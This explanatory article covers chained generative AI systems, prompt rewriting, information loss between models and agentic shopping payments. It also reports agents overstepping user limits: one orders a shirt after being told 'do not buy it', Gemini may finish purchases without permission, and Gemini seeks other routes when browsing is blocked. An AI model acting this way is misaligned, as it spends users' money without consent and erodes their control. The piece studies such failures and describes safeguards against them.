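# Chained generative AI systems that act without human review, and what they hide

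## What a chained generative system is

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of examples to produce new text, pictures, sound or video. A chained generative system connects several such models, or connects one to outside services, so that each part's output becomes the next part's input. The last part is often an ordinary service, such as a shop's ordering system or an airline's booking page. For example, a person might type a sentence into a chat app and later receive a package. In between, several programs pass along text and pictures, and usually nobody looks at most of it.

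A *chain* is two or more generative models, or a model and outside services, connected so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. A *step* is one call to a model or an outside service within the chain. A *hand-off* passes the output of one step to the next. That output can be text, a picture, structured data (a form with named fields such as product and quantity) or the raw numbers that a model computes internally. A step normally receives only what the hand-off delivers, so if a later step needs information from the start of the chain, the developer has to include it deliberately.

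Text models, also known as large language models, perform most of the tasks in these systems. They take in text, and often pictures too, and produce text. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen are chat products with text models at their core. An image generator turns a written description into a picture. A vision model takes a picture, usually with a question about it, and answers in text. One large model can often do more than one of these jobs.

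A text model only produces text, so it can't buy a cupcake without a program around it that turns certain pieces of that text into actions. The developer gives the model a list of available tools, with a description of each and the details it requires. To use a tool, the model produces a structured message called a *tool call*, such as `add_to_basket(item="iced cupcake", quantity=16)`. The surrounding program sends the request to the shop and adds the shop's reply to the model's input. The model then produces its next message, which may be another tool call. An *agent* is a model that a developer has set up to repeat this loop, choosing and carrying out actions through software until the task is done or it stops without finishing.

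### The birthday table

In the following invented example, a parent writes to a fictional party-planning app: "Design a birthday table for 12 children and order what is in the picture. No nuts. Under £80." The app already has the parent's card details and treats the message as permission to buy.

1. A text model receives the parent's message. It produces a description for the image generator: "A cheerful birthday table for twelve children, pastel bunting, paper plates, a big tray of nut-free cupcakes with white icing, soft daylight." The app's own code copies the £80 into a spending limit for later. The parent sees a line reading "Designing your table".

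2. An image generator receives the description and produces a picture. The tray in it holds 15 cupcakes. They look like cupcakes; no picture could show whether they contain nuts. The parent sees the picture and likes it.

3. A vision model receives the picture, together with the app's standing instruction to list the food and the quantities. It produces a list with one entry: cupcakes, white icing, 16. The parent sees nothing of this.

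4. An agent receives the list and the £80 limit. It searches a bakery's online shop, puts 16 iced cupcakes in the basket and pays £74. The parent sees "Your party food is on its way. Total £74." The next day 16 almond cupcakes arrive.

Under the strict definition, the agent's search, basket and payment are separate steps, because each is a separate call to the shop. In the example, they appear together as step 4.

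Each output looks acceptable on its own. The description mentions nuts, and the picture matches the description as far as anyone could tell by looking. The list is off by one, and the order matches the list exactly and comes in under budget. The miscount costs the parent a few pounds. The almonds are the more serious fault because they could put a child in hospital, yet no step got them visibly wrong.

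The app's developer could have kept the words "no nuts" by sending the parent's original message to the agent along with the list. The agent could then have searched for nut-free cupcakes. The app kept the £80 limit because a payment has an obvious place for a maximum, but a list of things in a picture has no obvious place for an allergy.

### Fixed chains and chains that an agent assembles

The party app is a fixed chain. A developer set its steps in advance, and for every customer the app turns a description into a picture, the picture into a list and the list into an order.

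In a self-assembled chain, the agent picks each step as it runs, based on what the last one returned. TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026) described an example in October, from a trial of Alibaba's assistant Qwen Go. The assistant looked through a user's flight history, found a delay that qualified for compensation and phoned to claim it. When the call failed, it switched to the company's text-based customer support and got 70 yuan in cash. A user who had asked only for the money might never have considered which channel the assistant would use.

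Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes similar behaviour in the company's own agent. Google has since renamed the product Tasks. Gemini chooses which websites to use for a task. If the user stops it from browsing, it tries to find another way to continue, such as opening a browser on a remote computer or using a different tool, or it may abandon the task. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a separate stop button.

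An engineer can diagram a fixed chain before it runs and test each hand-off in turn. But the agent determines the route of a self-assembled chain during the run, and two runs of the same request may take different routes. Anyone who wants to know what happened then depends on somebody having kept a *trace*, the time-ordered record of every input, output and tool call in one run.

Many products combine the two. When a user asks Gemini on an Android phone to order groceries, Gemini first follows a rule set by Google. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that if the shop's service is already connected to Gemini, Gemini uses that connection. Otherwise, Gemini taps through the shop's app on the screen and has to work out the steps itself.

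### One chat window, several models

It is hard to tell from a chat window how many models an app uses. The party app might use four models from four suppliers, or it might use one large model for the description, the list and the order, calling it separately each time with different instructions. Separate calls to one model still form a chain. Each call starts from whatever the program supplies, so a model that received "no nuts" in step 1 will not have that information in step 4 unless the program passes it on.

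Commercial products tend to present all this as a single assistant. When Alibaba (2026) upgraded its Qwen app in January, it described a "tiered multi-agent architecture" behind a new feature, Task Assistant. The feature phones restaurants, plans trips with several stops and processes up to 100 documents at once. The user deals with one app, but "tiered" suggests that some agents hand work down to others.

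The agents behind a window can also belong to different companies. Wu (2026) reported in *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents, onboards KFC, Luckin Coffee, Mixue* that Alibaba had opened the Qwen app to other firms, which can run agents there under their own brands. A fast-food chain's agent can therefore end up handling a request that a user made to Alibaba's assistant.

### Three kinds of opacity

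A result is opaque to someone who cannot see or reconstruct how it came about. We always need to specify who that is, because the parent, the app's developer and the bakery each lack different information. In the birthday example, the opacity has three sources.

Some of what the system hides lies inside a model. The vision model reported 16 cupcakes where the picture shows 15. Even the developer, the best-placed observer, can compare the picture with the answer and still not know why the model miscounted, because the answer came from an enormous number of arithmetic operations with no labels a person could read. Asking the model for its reasons produces more text, which may or may not match what led to the number.

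The opacity at the hand-offs, by contrast, comes largely from design choices about what to store and what to show. The description sent to the image generator and the list sent to the agent are in plain English, but the parent never sees them, and the developer can read them only if the app stored them.

When a chain crosses companies, the obstacle is that each firm holds only its own part of the record. The bakery has the recipe and an order for 16 cupcakes, but doesn't know that a parent wrote "no nuts". The app's developer has the parent's message, but may have only the name and price of the cupcakes that the shop sent back. Anyone with both records could have seen the danger before the van left. Neither better logging inside the app nor a breakthrough in understanding how vision models count would have brought the two records together.

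### From the plugins of 2023 to agents that shop

Two research systems published in March 2023 used a text model to direct other models. Visual ChatGPT, from researchers at Microsoft, linked ChatGPT, which then handled only text, to about twenty image models. Software between them converted pictures into file names and written descriptions, so that ChatGPT could decide what to do with a picture it could not view. HuggingGPT, from Zhejiang University and Microsoft, followed later that month. In that system, ChatGPT split a request into smaller tasks, chose a model for each from the public catalogue of the company Hugging Face based on the models' written descriptions, had the models run, and wrote an answer from the results.

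The same month, OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, such as the travel search site Kayak, the grocery delivery firm Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 plugins available that June and described how a request was handled. Each plugin had one description for people and another for the model. Once a user had switched the plugin on, the platform added the model's description to the model's input, along with the kinds of request the plugin accepted. If the user then asked for a flight, the model matched the question against the description, selected the right kind of request, filled in the details and sent it to Kayak's server. The server did the search and returned the results, which the model turned into a reply. The user and the plugin had no direct contact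 apart from a few moments such as logging in.

That arrangement already had the weaknesses of the birthday chain on a smaller scale. Kayak told the model in its specification that the departure point would be approximated if the user had not named one, so a traveller could get fares from an airport that nobody had chosen. ChatGPT could also add information the user had not typed, such as a country and state. OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before requests that might alter a user's data, but Iqbal and colleagues judged the company's restrictions insufficient. They also cited anecdotal evidence and some developers' experience that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

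In August 2023, most AI tools still could not buy things. *Nervous About ChatGPT?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) gives the example of ordering a pizza. A chatbot could recommend toppings, but most AI tools could not place the order. Google's older Assistant could fill in an online order form but could not pick the restaurant. Schneier and Sanders expected someone to combine the two abilities, and suggested that more sensitive transactions should perhaps require a verified human in the loop, even if that slowed things down.

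The combination took longer to reach ordinary phones than the excitement of 2023 implied. In March 2026, Retail TouchPoints' *DoorDash, Uber Test Out True Agentic Ordering in Google Gemini* (2026) described agentic shopping as slow to arrive and reported that DoorDash and Uber were only then joining early tests. In September, an expert interviewed for CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* still said that it "isn't mainstream yet", but two months later Google was offering its agent for free.

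### Who confirms the order in 2026

In China, Alibaba's Qwen app has ordered food and booked flights and hotels from a single conversation since January 2026. At the launch, Wu Jia, a vice president of the company, asked it for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain. The app placed the order, applied the discounts and paid, and the tea arrived soon after. According to Alibaba, payment inside the chat follows "explicit user confirmation". Michigan Public (2026) described an everyday order, in which the app finds what nearby shops have and the user picks an item, specifies how they like it and pays with one tap. The user therefore chooses the product as well as approving the payment, and a parent ordering this way could at least have seen the cupcakes' name. TechNode reported that the newer Qwen Go showed the assistant's actions on screen and let the user step in or stop it. An option to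 interrupt is a weaker safeguard than a required confirmation, because the action goes ahead if the user does nothing.

Google has two arrangements that are easy to confuse because both use the Gemini name. One is the Android feature that operates other companies' apps inside a virtual phone. It prepares food orders, grocery baskets and rides, but leaves the last step to the user. If the user never takes that step, the items may stay in the cart. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people* that Google extended this feature to the UK, India and Japan on 10 November, for adults with certain recent phones. A British parent could now try something like step 4, but would have to make the final tap themselves.

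In its promotional article *Task Assistance with Gemini*, Google promises that Gemini "never spends your money or finalizes a booking" until the user has reviewed the details. On its help page for the same feature, Google warns that Gemini may make mistakes, such as adding the wrong quantity to the cart or completing a purchase without permission, and tells users that they are responsible for the results. These statements cannot both be strictly true. Google probably intends Gemini to wait for the user's confirmation but does not guarantee that it will.

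The other arrangement is Tasks, formerly Gemini Spark, which works across websites and can also telephone businesses to book appointments. On 17 November, Woodward announced that it was now free in six countries (*Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026), which Steele lists as the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India (*Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, 2026). Steele also reported that Gemini needs a person's approval before it gives out payment details or private account information. According to Newsroom America, Google designed the agent to pause before it clicks "Buy" and lets users set a hard spending cap (*Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). The same article quoted Woodward on the agent's mistakes: "we haven't eliminated all of them". Sometimes the agent leaves the final click to the user (Rijo,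 *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026).

The birthday app has no such pause. It treats the parent's first message as permission for every later step and relies on the £80 spending limit to restrict what the agent does. The limit didn't block the almond cupcakes because they were £6 under it.

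## How a request changes as it becomes a picture and then a list

The parent in the birthday example typed 18 words. A text model replaced them with a description that added pastel bunting, paper plates and soft daylight, and the image generator received only that description. Developers call this *prompt rewriting*. A user who finds something odd in the picture cannot easily tell whether the rewriter or the image generator introduced it.

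### What happens to the words

The app gives a text model the user's message along with the developer's standing instructions, which might call for a clear subject, details of the scene and an artistic style. The text model writes a new description that follows those instructions. The image generator's text encoder then turns the description into lists of numbers. The rest of the generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by those numbers, until a picture remains.

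*MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example from an experimental system developed largely at Google. The user asked for a studio close-up of an antique book with "knowledge is power" on its cover in gold, in thick and flowing "brushed calligraphy". The text model rewrote the request to show the book open on a polished mahogany table, with Rembrandt-style lighting, drifting dust and a shelf of old books behind. The picture improved in some ways, as the words appeared correctly on the cover and the book looked older. But the lettering didn't look brushed. The rewrite had omitted the word "brushed" and called for gold leaf like that in a medieval manuscript.

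Developers accept such losses because people write short, vague requests, which image generators handle badly. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report from the developers of an openly available image model, describes cases where a rewriter helps. If a request is to draw the result of 7 × 8, the multiplication has to be done before the drawing. Image generators count poorly, so a request for five apples is more likely to produce five if the rewriter lists them with their positions. "Add a title" doesn't specify the title's wording. A rewriter can also remove prohibited content from a request before the generator receives it.

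Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, measured the benefit of rewriting prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open generator. They broke each prompt into a checklist of requirements and had a vision model check the pictures against it. For prompts that only needed more detail, rewriting raised the share of requirements met from 69.3% to 72.1%. For prompts whose content the system had to infer, such as an idiom or the consequence of an event, the share rose from 37.7% to 50.8%. The rewriter also made each picture take 64% longer.

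### The DALL-E experiment of 2023

When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 was new, its developer interface sent every prompt through GPT-4 first by default, and users did not necessarily know this. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested how this hidden step affected users' results.

The researchers recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and analysed the work of the 1,893 who completed the task properly. Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture ranked in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the user's words alone. Participants did not know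 which version they had, or that a program might change what they typed.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and compared each with the target using CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. People whose prompts reached DALL-E 3 largely unchanged scored 0.0164 higher on similarity than the DALL-E 2 group, or about 0.19 standard deviations. People whose prompts went through the hidden rewriting scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the benefit of the better model, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 76%.

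A second analysis suggests why. The researchers ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which alone produced a gain of 0.0084, about half the total. The other half came from people adjusting to the new model. They wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and they tended to keep a prompt that worked and refine it. Hidden rewriting makes this kind of learning harder, because a person who changes one word and gets a different picture can't tell whether their word made the difference. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

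The task was hard for a rewriter, though, because any added detail counts against someone who is copying a particular picture. A parent who wants a cheerful party table may be glad of the bunting, and Jahani and colleagues accept that automatic rewriting could be useful elsewhere. However, the experiment probably understates the harm for this task, because the instruction to leave the words alone did not always work and the system also rewrote some of the comparison group's prompts.

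### Rewriting in 2026

DALL-E 3 is now a historical case, but image systems still rewrite prompts. According to Abdulrahman and colleagues, production systems do this with a text model before generating anything. *Boogu-Image-0.1* describes the practice as common among open models and says the internal practices of the leading closed systems, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-Pro, are largely undisclosed. A person using one of those closed systems may be unable to find out what wording produced their picture.

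Rewriters still help newer image generators. These generators are now fairly reliable at drawing what a prompt states outright, including objects, counts and positions, but they still often miss what it implies. On prompts that require inference, rewriting raised the share of requirements met by the newer generator Qwen-Image-2.1 from 42.0% to 61.6%, a larger gain than for the older Stable Diffusion model.

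Earlier prompt rewriters typically expanded a prompt in a single pass, and the Boogu developers complain that many produced overlong descriptions with invented details. Their own rewriter works through the request before rewording it. The system around it can also send the request to either a fast generator or a slower, stronger one, depending on how difficult the request looks.

Those developers make the best case for rewriting. They say a rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer". It should leave a request essentially as it is if the request is already clear and free of contradictions, and intervene only where the meaning is uncertain. On that principle, rewriting can improve the user's prompt but never make it worse.

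However, this is a design goal, and it depends on the text model recognising clear requests. The report's own example is not very reassuring. The prompt "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" became a dark navy chalkboard with three sections, a book, a shopping cart and a rocket. The rewriter supplied nearly all of that, though the result may well be a better poster. The scores are consistent with this. On one benchmark with English prompts, the version of the base model with the reasoning rewriter scored almost nine points higher for creativity but only three points higher for alignment, which is the more relevant measure for a translator.

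Even a perfect translation would not have solved the parent's problem, because the rewriter writes for an image generator, and neither "no nuts" nor "under £80" is visible in a picture. Dropping both would leave the picture just as good, so a test of picture quality would not detect the loss. It would matter only at the bakery, and no image benchmark covers that step.

### Showing the user what the system inferred

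One remedy is to show the user the inferred requirements. The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) does this while it questions the user. Someone who asks for "an app icon for hiking" gets a question about the main element, with pictures of mountains, boots, backpacks and trails to choose from. Each answer becomes a line in a panel of requirements. The user can edit these lines or add new ones before the system turns them into a prompt.

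The researchers gave 128 people a design task, with half using this system and half using an ordinary prompt box. Those using the system rated the match between their intention and the result 19.8% higher. They also needed fewer pictures, an average of 4.88 compared with 8.06, and the workload they reported was not significantly different.

The study tested the questions and the panel together, so it is unclear how much of that came from the panel. The evidence for the panel itself is participants' comments and actions. One participant praised being able to see and edit the requirements before the picture existed: "I can understand that the AI has understood what I am asking for." Participants added 98 requirements and edited 58, together about 13% of all logged actions. So people did use the panel to correct the system, though they spent most of their effort answering its questions.

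A panel like this would suit the party app. A line reading "Food: no nuts" would show the parent that the app had registered the allergy, and a missing line would warn anyone who noticed. Wen and colleagues note, in discussing bias, that an editable panel helps only if the user spots what is wrong. The app would also have to keep the panel attached to the request after the picture was finished, which a tool made only for drawing doesn't need to do.

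### Rewriting that leaves no text

A panel or a log can show a rewritten prompt only if one exists. In November 2026, Abdulrahman and colleagues described a method, SUBTEXT, that trains the effect of rewriting into the image model. They wanted to avoid running a large text model for every picture, which is slow and expensive.

The researchers first had a large text model rewrite about 65,600 training prompts. They then froze the image generator and trained only its text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers. During training, the encoder received the original prompt. At each step of removing noise, the researchers compared the direction the generator moved with the direction it would have taken from the rewritten prompt, and adjusted the encoder to shrink the difference. Eventually the original prompt steered the generator much as the rewritten one would have.

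This recovered 93% of the rewriter's benefit on prompts that needed only more detail. On prompts that required inference it recovered just 20%, apparently because the added content had no place of its own in the encoder's output. The researchers reserved spare positions after the prompt, called slots, and trained them to resemble the encodings of the words the rewrite had added. For "a cherry tree in winter", those words included "bare", "snow-covered" and "branches". With the slots, the encoder recovered 41% of the benefit on inference prompts and matched the rewriter on prompts that needed only more detail. Each picture took only 1% longer to generate than with no rewriting.

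The encoder now adds snow and bare branches to the cherry tree, though no text in the chain mentions them. A developer who stored all of that text would see the user's own words go in and a picture come out, and could reasonably conclude that nothing had rewritten the request. A hidden rewrite in text is easier to deal with, because the developer can at least save it.

The researchers could read the slots to a limited extent. They compared the slots for each prompt with the words added to 50 prompts, and on inference prompts the closest match was the right one 23.5% of the time, against 2% by chance. Slots borrowed from a different prompt made the pictures worse than no slots at all, which confirms that the generator uses their contents. But such unreliable matching is a poor substitute for reading a sentence. Raw internal numbers passed between models are similarly hard to read.

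SUBTEXT also learns the mistakes of the rewriter that trained it. Because rewriters sometimes also serve as safety filters, Abdulrahman and colleagues advise developers who rely on this filtering to use other safeguards.

### What a vision model leaves out

At the next hand-off, a vision model turns the picture back into text. Its answer depends heavily on the question. The party app asks for food and quantities, so the list will probably omit the bunting and might also omit a handwritten sign beside the cupcakes.

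In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) show what can happen to the missing details. They asked a vision model, LLaVA-NeXT, to describe the activity or emotion of the person in each photograph in no more than 50 to 60 words, ignoring everything else. They then gave each description to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and compared the people in the new pictures with those in the photographs. The main experiment used one round per photograph because smaller tests had shown that further rounds changed little.

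The photographs came from two collections. PHASE contains everyday scenes, labelled by emotion and by activity, such as sports, eating and dancing. RAF-DB consists mostly of close-ups of faces, sorted by expression. The vision model's descriptions rarely mentioned sex, age or ethnicity, and usually referred to "the person" or "they". The image generator still had to depict these traits, so it produced whichever ones its training made likely.

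| Photographs | People who appeared | Share in the originals | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Younger | 33.05% | 85.78% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Female | 22.80% | 66.24% |
| Happiness (PHASE) | Younger | 20.04% | 65.13% |
| Happiness (RAF-DB) | Female | 59.14% | 91.96% |
| Happiness (RAF-DB) | Asian | 16.37% | 0.65% |

The weighted Jaccard index, one of the study's measures of drift, compares the two sets of shares by adding up the smaller share in each category and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. Identical distributions score 1. For sex in the dance and music pictures, the smaller shares are 22.80% (female, before) and 33.76% (male, after), and the larger ones are 66.24% and 77.20%. This gives about 0.39, close to the study's 0.40, which was calculated from the exact counts. Skin tone in the same pictures changed much less, with a score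 of 0.89.

These are some of the largest shifts. Most activities showed only modest changes in the balance of men and women, and not every change followed a stereotype. The sports pictures, for example, gained women. Some of the apparent drift may also come from a change in labelling. People had labelled the original photographs, but there were too many generated pictures to label by hand, so the researchers used LLaVA. A fall from 16% to under 1% is probably too big to explain that way, but the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

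The round trip also affected what the description was supposed to preserve. The vision model chose "happiness" for 83% to 85% of the happy RAF-DB faces, but for only about half of the pictures generated from their descriptions. Sports, by contrast, became easier to recognise. A plausible explanation is that a word like "tennis" implies a whole scene, while a slight smile is hard to describe precisely enough for another model to redraw it.

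### Telephone games

In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the conversion by having GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 alternate between description and picture for five rounds. Even when the starting text named a single common object, that object disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. In one of their illustrations, a cow becomes a pig.

They also tested 400 pairs of objects side by side, playing three games with each pair. For 246 pairs, at least one object went missing at some point. That criterion is strict, since a single failure in 15 rounds was enough. The researchers had also chosen the pairs to cover a range of similarity, so many were combinations that few people would ask for. Systems from OpenAI and two Chinese companies, StepFun and Alibaba, tended to have trouble with the same pairs, with correlations of around 0.5. Switching to another supplier's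 models would therefore give developers only partial protection.

Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study in which Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau let an image generator and a model that describes images run in a loop without human intervention. Even with varied starting prompts, the pictures soon settled into a small set of familiar themes, such as atmospheric cityscapes. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the result held with four different generators, four different describing models and longer initial prompts. In loops of up to 1,000 exchanges, the pictures became consistent after about 100, then sometimes jumped to another generic theme several hundred exchanges later. Hintze attributes this to the training data: "the common denominator in those images is what we take pictures of."

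The party app converts words to a picture and back only once, so these figures overstate what it would lose. *LatentUMM* (2026) offers some evidence on shorter runs, measuring how far the internal representation had moved from its starting point after each conversion. Its experiments used 1,000 samples and models that handle both text and pictures. In the ordinary model, the distance grew steadily. Training aimed at keeping the two forms consistent reduced the drift, so some of it comes from how developers train the models.

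The test closest to the birthday chain appears in *UniCorn* (2026). In its benchmark, UniCycle, which has 1,401 test items, a model generates a picture from an instruction and then answers questions about the instruction using only the picture. A developer could test the party app the same way. The app might get better at a fair question like "How many cupcakes are there?", but practice would not help it answer "Did the customer forbid nuts?", because a picture without nuts doesn't show whether the customer forbade them.

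### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory explains the difference between those two questions. Let X stand for the parent's request, Y for the picture and Z for the list. The *mutual information* between X and Y, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the picture gives no clue to the request, I(X;Y) is zero.

In the party app, the vision model receives the picture and a standing instruction that is the same for every customer. Once the picture is fixed, the request has no further influence on the list. Mathematicians write this as X → Y → Z and call it a Markov chain. The *data processing inequality* says that in any such chain

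I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The list can't contain more information about the request than the picture did. The proof takes only a few lines. There are two ways to split up the information that the picture and the list together carry about the request:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information the list adds about the request for someone who already has the picture. It is zero because the vision model worked from the picture alone, so I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

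Suppose half of all customers forbid nuts in their requests. Whether a particular customer did so is then one bit of information. If iced cupcakes look the same with or without almonds, the app will produce the same range of pictures for both groups. The picture then carries zero bits about whether the customer forbade nuts, and so does the list, even if the vision model makes no errors.

Suppose instead that the image generator drew a small "nut-free" sign in one out of five pictures when the description included those words, and never drew one otherwise. The picture would then carry about 0.11 bits of information. A vision model that reported every sign would pass on all of that information, but it could not help the four out of five allergic customers whose pictures had no sign. The app could also hide a message in the picture file, as companies do with watermarks, but sending the words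 separately would be simpler.

The miscount is a different kind of error. The picture showed all 15 cupcakes, so a better model could count them correctly without violating the inequality.

The theorem still allows the words "no nuts" to appear in the list. A vision model might put "nut-free" beside the food at every children's party because its training data often paired the two. The list would then be the same for families with and without an allergy, so it would carry no information about what this parent wanted, even if it happened to protect the child. A developer could deliberately make "nut-free" the default, which might be sensible, but a default can't help with a requirement that nobody anticipated.

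The inequality is also consistent with the gains from rewriting. A text model that turns "a cherry tree in winter" into bare branches and snow adds knowledge about cherry trees, but it can't add knowledge about this particular user beyond what the prompt and the rest of its input contain.

### Passing the original request to every step

The limit holds only if the vision model receives nothing but the picture and its fixed instruction. If the app also sends the parent's message, the list depends on both X and Y, so the chain X → Y → Z no longer describes the system and the limit no longer applies. The list can then carry up to all the information in the request. For the nuts, the maximum rises from zero bits to one. The limit never applied to the £80, because that figure did not pass through the picture.

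The same reasoning applies to models that exchange only text. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) sets up an experiment with three text models in a row. The first writes a neutral report on a document, the second assesses the report, and the third classifies the document from the assessment, without receiving the document. A detail missing from the report never reaches the third model, just as the allergy never reached the bakery agent.

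Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue for a single model over a team. The messages a team derives from the single model's input can't carry more information about the correct answer than that input does. Given the same input, a single model could in principle write the same messages and apply the team's decision rule, so its best achievable performance is at least as good as the team's.

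The qualifier "in principle" matters here. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the argument assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that a model extracts as much from a long input as from a short one. Real models can lose track of information in long inputs. When Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the single model's input by masking and replacing parts of it, the team did better. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison also holds the total amount of reasoning constant, and that the limit need not apply to teams when a task requires separate tools or an input too large to handle in one piece.

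These are good reasons not to copy every document and every intermediate result into every step. They have little force against copying 18 words.

A model may not follow the user's words even when it has them. Wan and colleagues' system turns the original prompt into yes/no questions, then checks each rewritten prompt and each new picture against them. For the antique book, there were ten questions, including whether the lettering seemed to have thick brushstrokes. Because the questions came from the user's prompt, they still covered the brushwork after the rewrite had lost the word.

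Comparing each attempt with the original does not guarantee improvement either. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), a vision model compares a target picture with an image generator's latest attempt and issues corrections for up to ten turns. The vision model influenced the quality of the result more than the generator did, but whether repeated correction improved the picture or made it worse depended on the generator.

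For the party app, a yes/no check on the picture would also need a "cannot tell" option. That should be the answer to "Are the cupcakes free of nuts?", because a forced yes would be a guess and a forced no would make the app redraw a good picture. Giving the vision model the parent's message could cause a related problem. The model might list "nut-free cupcakes, 15", leaving the agent no way to determine whether "nut-free" described the food or the customer's wishes. Separate fields for what is in the picture and for requirements that somebody still has to check with the shop would avoid this confusion.

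## How a model's output becomes a paid order

The agent in the birthday app starts with one line of text (cupcakes, white icing, 16) and an £80 limit, and finishes by making a payment. Most of the steps in between are ordinary online shopping, and the bakery treats the order like any other.

### From the list to the receipt

The model first produces a tool call for a search, such as `search_shop(query="cupcakes white icing")`. The bakery's reply lists each product's name, price and identifying code. The model picks a product, and its next call adds 16 of that product to the basket.

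Before sending a call, the program can check its form and reject a quantity of "some" or a product code that doesn't exist. It can't detect a wrong quantity that is correctly formatted, such as 16 when it should have been 15.

The bakery then needs to know whose order this is. Suppose the parent linked a bakery account to the app months ago by logging in on the bakery's own page and pressing "Allow". The bakery gave the app an *access token*, a string of characters that the app attaches to later requests instead of a password. The bakery can work out from the token which account to use and what kinds of action the parent has permitted. Many websites do this with a standard called OAuth. Access tokens often expire quickly, but an app can usually get a new one without asking the user again.

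The bakery returns a total of £74. The app's code compares that with £80 and allows the payment, using either the stored card or a *payment token*, which is a substitute card number. This is different from an access token, which opens the parent's account at the shop. The bakery sends back an order number, and the model uses it to write the parent's confirmation message.

The app's code checked the total, the bakery's software checked the access token, and the card company's software checked the card. Only the app had the parent's message, and its code used nothing from it except the £80.

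### Old permissions and new instructions

Aashis Luitel gives a starker case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and adds "do not buy it", but the agent orders one. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge, and all three may be accurate.

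The order goes through because the permission and the instruction are in different places. Weeks earlier, the user approved a connection that allows checkout. Today's instruction, "do not buy it," exists only as text in the model's input. If the model produces a checkout call anyway, the program attaches a valid token and sends the request. The retailer has no reason to refuse, since the instruction never leaves the company that runs the agent.

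Shops could issue separate tokens for searching and for ordering. An agent with only a search token could not have bought the shirt, whatever its model produced. But something would first have to interpret the user's sentence to decide that the task needs only a search token. Separate tokens would also not help the parent, who did want the app to buy something.

Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. The provider would sign them so that the retailer and the payment service could check who had issued them and whether anyone had altered them. According to Fortune, payment systems have begun to put together the components this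 would require.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

One such system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which is turning it into a standard. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may play several of them.

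| Role | Main job | In the birthday order | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the basket and carries out the purchase | The party app's agent | Yes, AP2 expects this |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are authorising and gets their consent | An approval screen, which the app lacks | No |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment and checks that the agent may use it | The parent's digital wallet | Yes |
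| Merchant | Provides the basket and checks that the agent may buy those items | The bakery | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment and checks that it belongs to this basket | The bakery's card processor | Yes |

As a qualification to the last column, a bakery may let a language model talk to customers' agents, but it must run the checks AP2 assigns to it in deterministic code. This is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input.

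The roles exchange *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A device signs a record by running a calculation on it and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. If somebody later changes 16 cupcakes to 61 in the record, the check fails.

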